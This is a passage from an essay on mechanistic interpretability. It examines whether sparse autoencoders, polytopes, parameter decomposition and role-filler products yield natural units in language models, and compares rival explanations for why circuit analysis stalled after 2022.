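Runs can persistently learn different features even when there is a common structure to find. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features of different runs lie in largely the same subspace. Suppose one run learns three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart, and another learns the same three rotated by 60 degrees. Each direction then has a cosine similarity of only 0.5 with its nearest counterparts, so no features match, but both sets span the same plane.

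The researchers also tested seed dependence on artificial data, where they knew the true features. Eighty features pointed in general directions in a 32-dimensional space, and another 20 shared a plane. The autoencoders recovered the first group almost perfectly in every run, but features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. All 100 features were real because the researchers had put them in the data, so we can't use seed dependence alone to determine whether a model's units exist.

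Another possibility is that some units aren't single directions. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) discusses concepts that lie on curves or surfaces in activation space. GPT-2's representation of the days of the week, for example, seems to form a circle. An autoencoder can use a small group of directions that span the shape, or it can cover the shape with features that each respond to one stretch of it. In the second case, the number of features depends on how finely the dictionary divides the shape, so we would expect splitting. Bhalla and colleagues suggest searching for groups of features rather than individual ones.

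### How much very large dictionaries leave out

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 test of completeness on GPT-4. Replacing one layer's activations with a 16-million-feature autoencoder's reconstruction of them raised the loss to that of a model trained with about 10% of GPT-4's training compute.

This measure makes small errors look large, because loss falls very slowly late in training. In the 67-million-parameter model that Bushnaq and colleagues studied, a rise in loss from 2.71 to 2.84 reduced the figure to 27%. Still, the GPT-4 result came from replacing only one layer, and replacing every layer would presumably do much more damage. Bushnaq and colleagues also say that researchers rarely report this measure, so it is hard to tell how much newer autoencoders have improved.

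### Five meanings of "monosemantic"

Part of the disagreement is about what a good unit would be. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* distinguishes five criteria that researchers use to decide whether a unit is monosemantic. These criteria only partly match the earlier tests for a natural unit.

| Criterion for monosemanticity | Closest test for a natural unit |
|---|---|
| Active on a coherent set of inputs | A person can describe the part |
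| Reliably detects a particular concept | A person can describe the part |
| Has a short description | A person can describe the part |
| Plays a single causal role | The part has one role |
| Doesn't split into smaller components | None |

The criteria can disagree about the same feature. The inputs that activate the "starts with L" feature may be coherent, in that they all start with L, but the feature doesn't reliably detect such words because of absorption. The Einstein feature has a short description but splits into pieces.

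The other three tests for a natural unit (completeness, little interaction and stability) have no counterpart in the table because they apply to a whole set of units. For example, a dictionary could contain only monosemantic features and still leave out half of what the model does.

The paper argues that a unit has to meet only two requirements to be monosemantic. It must correspond to a single causally relevant variable in the model's computation, and splitting it further must not improve the explanation at the chosen level of detail. By this standard, splitting is not automatically a failure. The Einstein feature might be a good unit for explaining how the model picks out a person, but a bad one for explaining why it mentioned Germany.

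This makes the distinction between units that haven't been found and units that don't exist less sharp. The researcher chooses the level of detail, but whether some variable at that level affects the output is a fact about the model. But current measurements mostly test descriptions. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), for example, scores a description at a chosen level of detail by how much it improves predictions of a feature's activity on new examples. As with OpenAI's scores for neurons, a good score doesn't show that the feature corresponds to one causal variable.

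### Regions of activation space

Features might also be poor units because a direction can mean different things at different strengths. In *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022) propose using regions of activation space instead. In a network with ReLU neurons, each pattern of active and inactive neurons defines a region with flat sides, called a polytope. Within each polytope, the network's output is a matrix times the input, plus a constant.

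A tiny network that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$ outputs $x$ when $x$ is between 0 and 1, and $2-x$ when $x$ is above 1. Increasing $x$ therefore raises the output in the first region and lowers it in the second. Black and colleagues saw something similar in an image classifier. When they scaled up the activations for a picture of a cougar without changing their direction, the classifier's answer changed to "cheetah".

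Their evidence for regions as units is mixed. Clusters of nearby activations mostly had a single meaning, both in the classifier and in GPT-2 small. In the trained network only, boundaries between regions were slightly denser between images of different classes than between images of the same class. But the classifier's answer often changed where boundaries were sparse, contrary to their prediction. The directions they found with a standard method also mostly seemed to have a single meaning, which was better than expected.

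The main problem is that there are too many regions to describe, since a layer with $n$ neurons has up to $2^n$ patterns of activity. Researchers can group similar regions, but Black and colleagues had not found a way to turn the groups into features that a person can understand independently. They were unsure whether the approach was worth the added complexity.

### Pieces of the weights

Autoencoders divide up a model's activations, but the model computes with its weights, so the natural units may be there instead. Parameter decomposition writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

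$$W \approx \sum_c u_c\, v_c^\top$$

Each piece reads one direction, $v_c$, and writes another, $u_c$. There can be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, which allows for superposition. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) tested an earlier version on small models, including toy models whose mechanisms were already known. The 2026 method works on a small but complete four-layer language model.

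The method looks for pieces of which only a few are necessary on any given token. Removing any combination of the others, wholly or partly, must not change the model's output much. During training, a search looks for the removal that changes the output most.

This requirement discourages splitting. Suppose the method learns two near-copies of a piece, each of which produces the correct output of 1 on the same input. If the method treats only one as necessary, the output is correct when the test removes the other, but the test may also leave it in, which makes the output 2. An ordinary autoencoder's loss includes no such test.

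Bushnaq and colleagues allowed their decomposition 38,912 pieces. It used about 10,000 of them, and about 205 were necessary on a typical token. When they varied the number allowed from half to four times as many, the number used stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 (by a slightly different count), while the number of transcoder features grew roughly in proportion to the dictionary size. This is good evidence for a definite set of units, because the number of pieces used did not depend on how many the researchers allowed.

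Finding the same number of pieces in two runs isn't conclusive evidence of a natural set of units, because the pieces themselves could differ. The training penalties also influence how finely the method divides the weights. Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs that some pieces still took part in two unrelated computations.

The pieces do seem to help in analyzing attention. In one layer, one query piece and one key piece together make several heads attend to recent tokens. Removing their interaction eliminates this attention in every head that had much of it. Someone using heads as units would have to describe the same behavior several times.

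The decomposition is far from complete. Running the model with only the necessary pieces gave the loss expected from 8–12% of its training compute, and randomly removing some of the unnecessary pieces gave the loss expected from 27%. This compares well with the GPT-4 result because it covers every layer, but the models are too different for a precise comparison. The output also degraded much more under a long search for damaging combinations of removals than under a short one. These results don't establish that the method can solve the problem in large models, since this model is about a thousand times smaller than Chinchilla.

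### Products of roles and fillers

A list of features also has trouble with structure. If a model represented a sentence as the sum of its word vectors, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would be identical. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, propose that models instead combine a vector $f_i$ for each word, the filler, with a vector $r_i$ for its position in the structure, the role. The representation is then

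$$W\left(\sum_i f_i \otimes r_i\right) + b$$

where $\otimes$ multiplies every number in one vector by every number in the other. Leaving out the verb, let "cats" be $(1,0)$ and "dogs" be $(0,1)$, and let the subject and object roles also be $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. The sums for the two sentences are

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} \quad\text{and}\quad \begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

so the model can tell them apart.

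A model that represents each word-role pair by combining a word vector with a role vector needs 1,010 vectors for 1,000 words and ten roles. A dictionary with a separate feature for each pair would need 10,000. If models work this way, autoencoders may split and merge features partly because they assign separate features to combinations that the model builds from smaller parts.

McCoy and colleagues found that this formula closely approximates representations in seven language models, the largest with 27 billion parameters. In their most detailed study, of GPT-OSS-20b, it worked for arithmetic, logic, code and language. Replacing a model's representation with the formula's output changed the model's behaviour little. They could also edit a sentence's representation so that "clever" described the lawyer instead of the doctor. The formula still worked when words appeared in roles they had never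 had in the data used to fit it, which would be surprising if every pair of word and role had its own unrelated direction.

This is impressive evidence for some structure beyond a list of features. However, the researchers supplied the roles and fillers themselves and tested domains where symbolic structure is expected, so the method is closer to top-down than bottom-up. It also describes what a representation contains but not how the layers compute it.

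### Useful without being unique

The evidence favors a mixed answer. Half of GPT-2's features reappear in almost every run, which would be odd if every way of dividing up activations were equally good. But the right level of detail seems to depend on the question, and no method has produced a complete set of units at any level.

Paulo and Belrose suggest treating a dictionary as a useful way of dividing up activations, rather than as a list of the features a model uses. Leask and colleagues similarly recommend choosing a dictionary size to suit the task. If units are only useful relative to a purpose, bottom-up analysis can probably still explain particular behaviours. Two circuits in different units can both be right if they lead to the same predictions about the effects of changing the input or the model, just as a point on a map can be correctly described by its distances north and east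 or by its bearing and total distance.

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, recommend treating the choice of unit as a hypothesis and checking which parts of an explanation still hold when the unit changes. In Tigges and colleagues' circuits, for example, the algorithm stayed much the same while individual heads swapped roles. *PhysSAE* (2026) makes a similar claim about networks trained to solve physics equations. Autoencoders trained on the same network learned different features, but a measure of how localised their causal effects are was stable across networks. The two results come from different comparisons, which weakens the evidence.

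Non-uniqueness is a bigger problem for claims about what a model lacks. Some researchers have hoped to list all of a model's features and use the list to check, for example, that it will never lie. If retraining the dictionary would reproduce only 30% of the list, the absence of a deception feature is weak evidence that the model won't lie. Non-uniqueness also makes it harder to build on earlier work, since researchers who use different dictionaries have to translate between them before combining their circuits.

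Units also have to remain useful in new conditions. Joshi and colleagues note that the available data limit which concepts researchers can separate, which was also the problem with harmfulness and refusal. It is also hard to measure which units are most useful. Chanin, in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, finds that two metrics in SAEBench, the standard test suite, are too unreliable to use, and that even with the suite's best metric it is hard to distinguish variants of the same type of autoencoder.

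Premise 1 can therefore still hold in a weaker form, in which bottom-up analysis needs units that support the same conclusions as other reasonable choices, even if the units differ. Researchers could test this by tracing one behaviour with several dictionaries trained from different seeds and checking whether the resulting circuits predict the same effects of interventions on the model.

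## Other explanations for the stall

Even if large models have natural units, something else may have held circuit work back. Several rival explanations fit the slowdown after 2022, and more than one could be true. They can be tested where their predictions differ from those of the missing-units explanation.

### Too much work for people

Wang and colleagues found their circuit by hand. If labour was the main obstacle, reducing it should have restarted circuit work with the old units, neurons and heads. But the resulting circuits should mostly have been ones that nobody could interpret if the obstacle was the units.

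Researchers automated the search for circuits first. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, introduced an algorithm called ACDC. It starts with every connection between a model's heads and MLP layers and works backwards from the output. At each connection, it substitutes the activation from a corrupted input, one that lacks the relevant clue, and checks how much the model's predictions change. It deletes the connection for good if

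$$D_{KL}(G \,\|\, H_{new}) - D_{KL}(G \,\|\, H) < \tau$$

Here $G$ is the full model, $H$ is what remains of it so far, $H_{new}$ is $H$ without the connection, and $D_{KL}$ measures how far apart two sets of predictions are. The researcher chooses the threshold $\tau$, and a lower threshold keeps more connections.

One test of ACDC, an automated method for finding circuits, used sentences such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small continues with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 connections, all of which people had already found by hand. It was less reliable on other tasks, where the result depended on which corrupted inputs and metric were used. People also still had to explain what the circuits did, so automating the search could not by itself show whether the labour required had caused the stall.

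Language models have since taken over some of the explaining. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.1 the parts of six published circuits and let it design experiments on each part. It made about 14 tool calls per part, and its explanations were competitive with the published ones but did not consistently match them. Part of this success may come from memory, because Claude could recite the indirect-object circuit, including the head numbers, without running any experiments. But its accuracy fell sharply when the researchers replaced more than 70% of the experimental signal with noise, so it also used the evidence.

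Some of the disagreements were due to problems with the published labels. An earlier study had labeled one head in Pythia-160M a previous-token head, but on 150 samples of ordinary text, the head attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time.

Haklay and colleagues also tested whether heads with the same label are interchangeable, by swapping their weights and measuring how much the model's predictions changed. They summarised the results with a silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is high when heads resemble others in their group more than heads outside it. In five circuits, the experts' groups scored between 0.02 and 0.21, while random groups scored about −0.2. The labels are therefore informative, but heads that share a label are far from interchangeable. We would expect this if heads are poor units. However, two heads could also do the same job while reading and writing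 different directions, and then a swap would fail even if both were good units.

*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 84 small transformers trained to follow known programs. The best agent picked the right type of role for 79% of the parts, but no agent's written descriptions scored above 0.59 out of 1. Bad units can't explain the errors, because each important part of these transformers carries out a known step. The stronger agents usually formed sensible hypotheses, then tested them incompletely or wrote code that failed.

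The same procedure worked on a real circuit in Llama 3 8B, which adds three numbers using ten components (heads and MLP layers). Three people rated the descriptions of these components. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got eight right and two partly right, while Gemini 3.1 Pro got only one fully right. Gemini's errors often came from treating activity that correlates with the answer as a cause of it. So an agent can explain architectural components in a model of this size, at least on a narrow task.

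Neuron circuits also contain too many neurons to interpret by hand. In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) automated the interpretation of neuron circuits they had traced in Llama 3.1 8B. They measured how much each input token contributes to a neuron and how much the neuron contributes to each likely output, grouped neurons with similar profiles, and had language models describe the groups. They scored each description by having another model predict the group's profile from it and correlating the prediction with the real profile. On the state-capitals task, the automatic descriptions of what drives each group did about as well as human ones (0.77 against 0.78), and those of what each group promotes did better (0.81 against 0.65).

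Circuit work with learned features needed the same labour. A person takes one to two hours to annotate an attribution graph. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) had a language model do it for 5 to 60 cents. The model found a group for the intermediate step, such as Texas, in 97 of 100 questions like the one about Dallas. On arithmetic, its labels were too coarse to show the known structure. Patel and colleagues then annotated graphs for 1,000 Wikipedia snippets, which would cost about $50 at 5 cents each. Another model picked ten for people to review, and two were interesting.

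These results show that labour was a real burden, but I doubt it was the main obstacle. Anthropic's researchers still grouped features by hand when they traced circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku, so circuit work on large models had resumed before this step was automated. Automation also changes the units. If a person can describe a group of neurons more easily than its separate members, the group is arguably a better unit, so ADAG's success fits both the labour explanation and the missing-units explanation.

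### Parts that replace each other

When a researcher removes one part of a model, other parts may compensate, which is called self-repair. Patching then makes the removed part look unimportant. In GPT-2 small, removing all three name movers causes only a 5% drop because backup heads compensate, so judging the name movers by that drop alone would suggest that they hardly matter.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, use a toy model to show what can go wrong. A part normally outputs $x = u$, where $u$ comes from the input, and a later part responds by adding $f$:

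$$y = x + f(x, u)$$

Suppose $u = 3$ and a researcher sets $x$ to zero.

| What the later part does | Normal run | After setting $x$ to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Erases $x$ | $3 - 3 = 0$ | $0 + 0 = 0$ |
| Replaces $x$ if it is missing | $3 + 0 = 3$ | $0 + 3 = 3$ |

The output stays the same in both cases, so patching gives the part an effect of zero, even though in the second case the part normally supplies the entire output. The researcher can tell the cases apart by checking the later part's contribution in the normal run, which is −3 in the first case and zero in the second.

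If self-repair caused the stall, patching one part at a time should give misleading results whatever unit is used, and removing a part together with those that compensate for it should reveal the missing effect. Some evidence supports this explanation. In Chinchilla, direct and total effects agreed only loosely, and the six neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that prepare a vowel after "an" matter together but hardly at all individually.

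GPT-2 small had plenty of self-repair, but researchers still found a circuit there. Redundancy could explain why larger models were harder only if it increased with size. Venkatesh counted how many heads he had to remove to disable a task, and the counts did not rise consistently with model size. The Llama addition circuit also contains redundant parts, and Khan and colleagues report that Claude recognised them as redundant. Self-repair seems to make individual measurements unreliable without making circuits impossible to find.

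### Circuits that fit the average prompt

Researchers usually look for circuits on simple tasks they design themselves, and the circuits they find may describe the task's template better than they describe the model. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) tested this on the indirect-object circuit. Wang and colleagues had reported that the circuit alone recovers 87% of the full model's logit difference, but that figure depended on details of the test. When Miller and colleagues removed connections instead of whole heads, following the token positions in the original circuit, the median score was well over 100%. Scores fell when they ignored those positions, or when they replaced activations with values from another prompt instead of an average.

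A circuit's score even depends on whether we average across prompts before or after calculating percentages. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 1 on another, while the circuit's is 3 and 2. Both average 2.5, so if we average first, as Wang and colleagues did, the circuit scores 100% despite not matching the model on either prompt. If we calculate each prompt's percentage first, we get 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%.

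The real circuit has this problem. Scores for the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers were in the tens of thousands of percent. Scores can get that large when the full model's output for one name is only slightly higher than for the other, which makes the denominator close to zero. Miller and colleagues conclude that the circuit is faithful on average but not on many individual prompts.

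They also show that the choice of test partly defines the task. One tiny transformer, compiled from a known program, computes what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". One of its connections carries only the tokens' positions. Positions don't change between prompts, so replacing the connection's activation with one from another prompt has no effect, and the connection seems unnecessary. But setting the activation to zero removes the position information, which makes the connection seem essential. The right circuit therefore depends on whether keeping track of positions is part of the task. Better units wouldn't resolve this, because researchers already know exactly what every part of this model does.

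If task choice is the main problem, changing the units should leave circuits just as dependent on the prompts and the test. The evidence so far is hard to interpret. Arora and colleagues compared neurons with autoencoder features on templated sentences, so both kinds of circuit might fail on ordinary text. Attribution graphs avoid averaging by explaining one prompt at a time, but researchers must then show that the explanation holds for other prompts. Polysemantic heads could also cause some of the variation between prompts, since a head's other roles may matter more with some names and objects than with others. Repeating Miller and colleagues' measurements with several kinds of unit would help separate the two explanations.

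Task choice also does little to explain why model size mattered, because the problem exists in GPT-2 small. This suggests that the 2022 success was smaller than it looked, so there was less of a stall than people think.

### Too complex to explain

Zou and colleagues doubt that circuits could fully explain a neural network even in principle. They cite evidence that image classifiers called ResNets, whose layers add to a running vector as a transformer's do, keep working after researchers remove entire layers. Language models have similar properties. Zou and colleagues infer that such networks refine their representations gradually, which they consider incompatible with a purely circuit-based explanation.

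The inference seems too strong. A circuit can contain spare parts, and eight of the 26 heads in the GPT-2 circuit are backups. *The Hydra Effect*, by McGrath and colleagues, is among the papers Zou and colleagues cite for robustness in language models, yet it describes self-repair with simple circuits and reports that they model the observed behavior surprisingly well. Gradual refinement isn't a problem in itself either. If 80 layers each add an equal amount in the same direction, removing one reduces the total by only 1.25%, but each layer's contribution is still easy to describe.

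In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, an essay for AI Frontiers, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) base their argument on the size of models instead. (Hendrycks is also one of Zou's co-authors, so the two arguments aren't fully independent.) An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation a person can hold in mind might take up a kilobyte, about a billion times less. If such a short explanation existed, they argue, developers could probably have built a much simpler model. A summary also leaves out rare cases, where many of the risks are. They compare AI models to the weather, which meteorologists predict without following every molecule.

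The complexity argument is a good one against a short explanation of everything a model does, but it is weaker against an explanation of one behaviour. Much of a model's size is presumably used to store facts, and an account of how it retrieves a state's capital doesn't have to list the capitals. Similarly, a program can be too long for anyone to remember and still have functions that a programmer can understand one at a time. This depends on the functions interacting little, which was one of the tests for a natural unit. If a model's parts all depend on each other, the complexity argument and the missing-units explanation are hard to tell apart.

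The two explanations differ in what they predict better units would achieve. If complexity is the obstacle, explanations built from even excellent units will be either too long to read or too incomplete to trust. Attribution graphs show some of this trade-off, since pruning makes them readable but less complete. Weight-sparse models are some evidence against the complexity explanation, because their circuits are much smaller than those of dense models with similar ability, although the models are very expensive to train.

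Partial explanations can also be useful, sometimes for rare cases. Gao and colleagues used their bracket circuit to predict that a tiny model would fail on long nested lists, the sort of edge case that Hendrycks and Hiscott expect a simple explanation to miss. Because the model was so small, this is far from showing that circuits can identify the risks of a large one.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also point to a decade of disappointing results, including work on Chinchilla and sparse autoencoders. Their list omits the circuits traced in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic had published two months earlier. Those circuits are incomplete, but they seem to provide at least some insight.

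### An easier question

Premise 4 is that top-down methods advanced on large models because they needed no complete set of units. They may have advanced because their task was smaller. A top-down method locates one variable, while circuit analysis has to explain how the model computes and uses that variable.

Suppose one model decides whether a number is even by checking the last digit, and another has memorised a list of even numbers. A probe for evenness could be equally accurate in both. Researchers could tell the models apart by their circuits, and would predict that only the first can handle numbers that weren't in its training data.

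This limit applies even when the target is a process. Zou and colleagues look for what they call functions, such as lying, by comparing prompts that require the model to carry out the process with reference prompts that don't. The resulting direction tracks whether the model is lying but doesn't explain how the model constructs the lie. They describe their approach as abstracting away from lower-level mechanisms.

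If the easier goal explains the difference, most of the gap should disappear when both kinds of method have the same goal. For control, a single neuron was enough in the state-capitals task. For detection, autoencoder features chosen with labelled examples came close to the difference of means in AxBench, although they did clearly worse than ordinary probes at detecting harmful intent. So neurons are good enough for some easy goals, and autoencoder features for others.

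Work on the harder goal, explaining a computation, gives premise 4 more support. Prakash and colleagues explained part of a computation in very large models without a complete list of parts. However, Sen Sharma and colleagues used ordinary attention heads to explain how a 70-billion-parameter model filters lists. Avoiding the unit problem seems to help explain some computations, but the early lead of top-down methods is weak evidence of this because most of those methods were not aimed at explaining computations.

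### The explanations compared

| Explanation | Distinctive prediction | Observation | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing units | Better units make circuits readable, even with the same labour and search method | Weight-sparse models have much smaller circuits, some of which people can describe fully | These models are small, and ordinary neurons match autoencoder features on a simple task |
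| Human labour | Cheap labour restarts work with neurons and heads | Agents explain some narrow circuits, but work on large models resumed while people still grouped features by hand | Agents are poor at testing their explanations, and grouping neurons also changes the units |
| Redundancy | Removing single parts misleads with any unit, and removing substitutes together reveals their effect | Backup heads hide the name movers' importance, and six neurons matter together but not alone | GPT-2 small has self-repair too, and there is little sign that redundancy grows with size |
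| Task choice | Circuits depend on the prompts and the test, whatever the units | The indirect-object circuit is faithful on average but not on many single prompts | Polysemantic heads may cause some of the variation |
| Complexity in principle | Even good units give explanations that are too long or too incomplete | Pruning attribution graphs makes them readable but less complete | Partial explanations can still predict behaviour, including some rare failures |
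| An easier question | The gap between the methods shrinks when they have the same goal | A single neuron can control a behaviour, and most directions don't explain a computation | Some top-down work has explained part of a computation in very large models |
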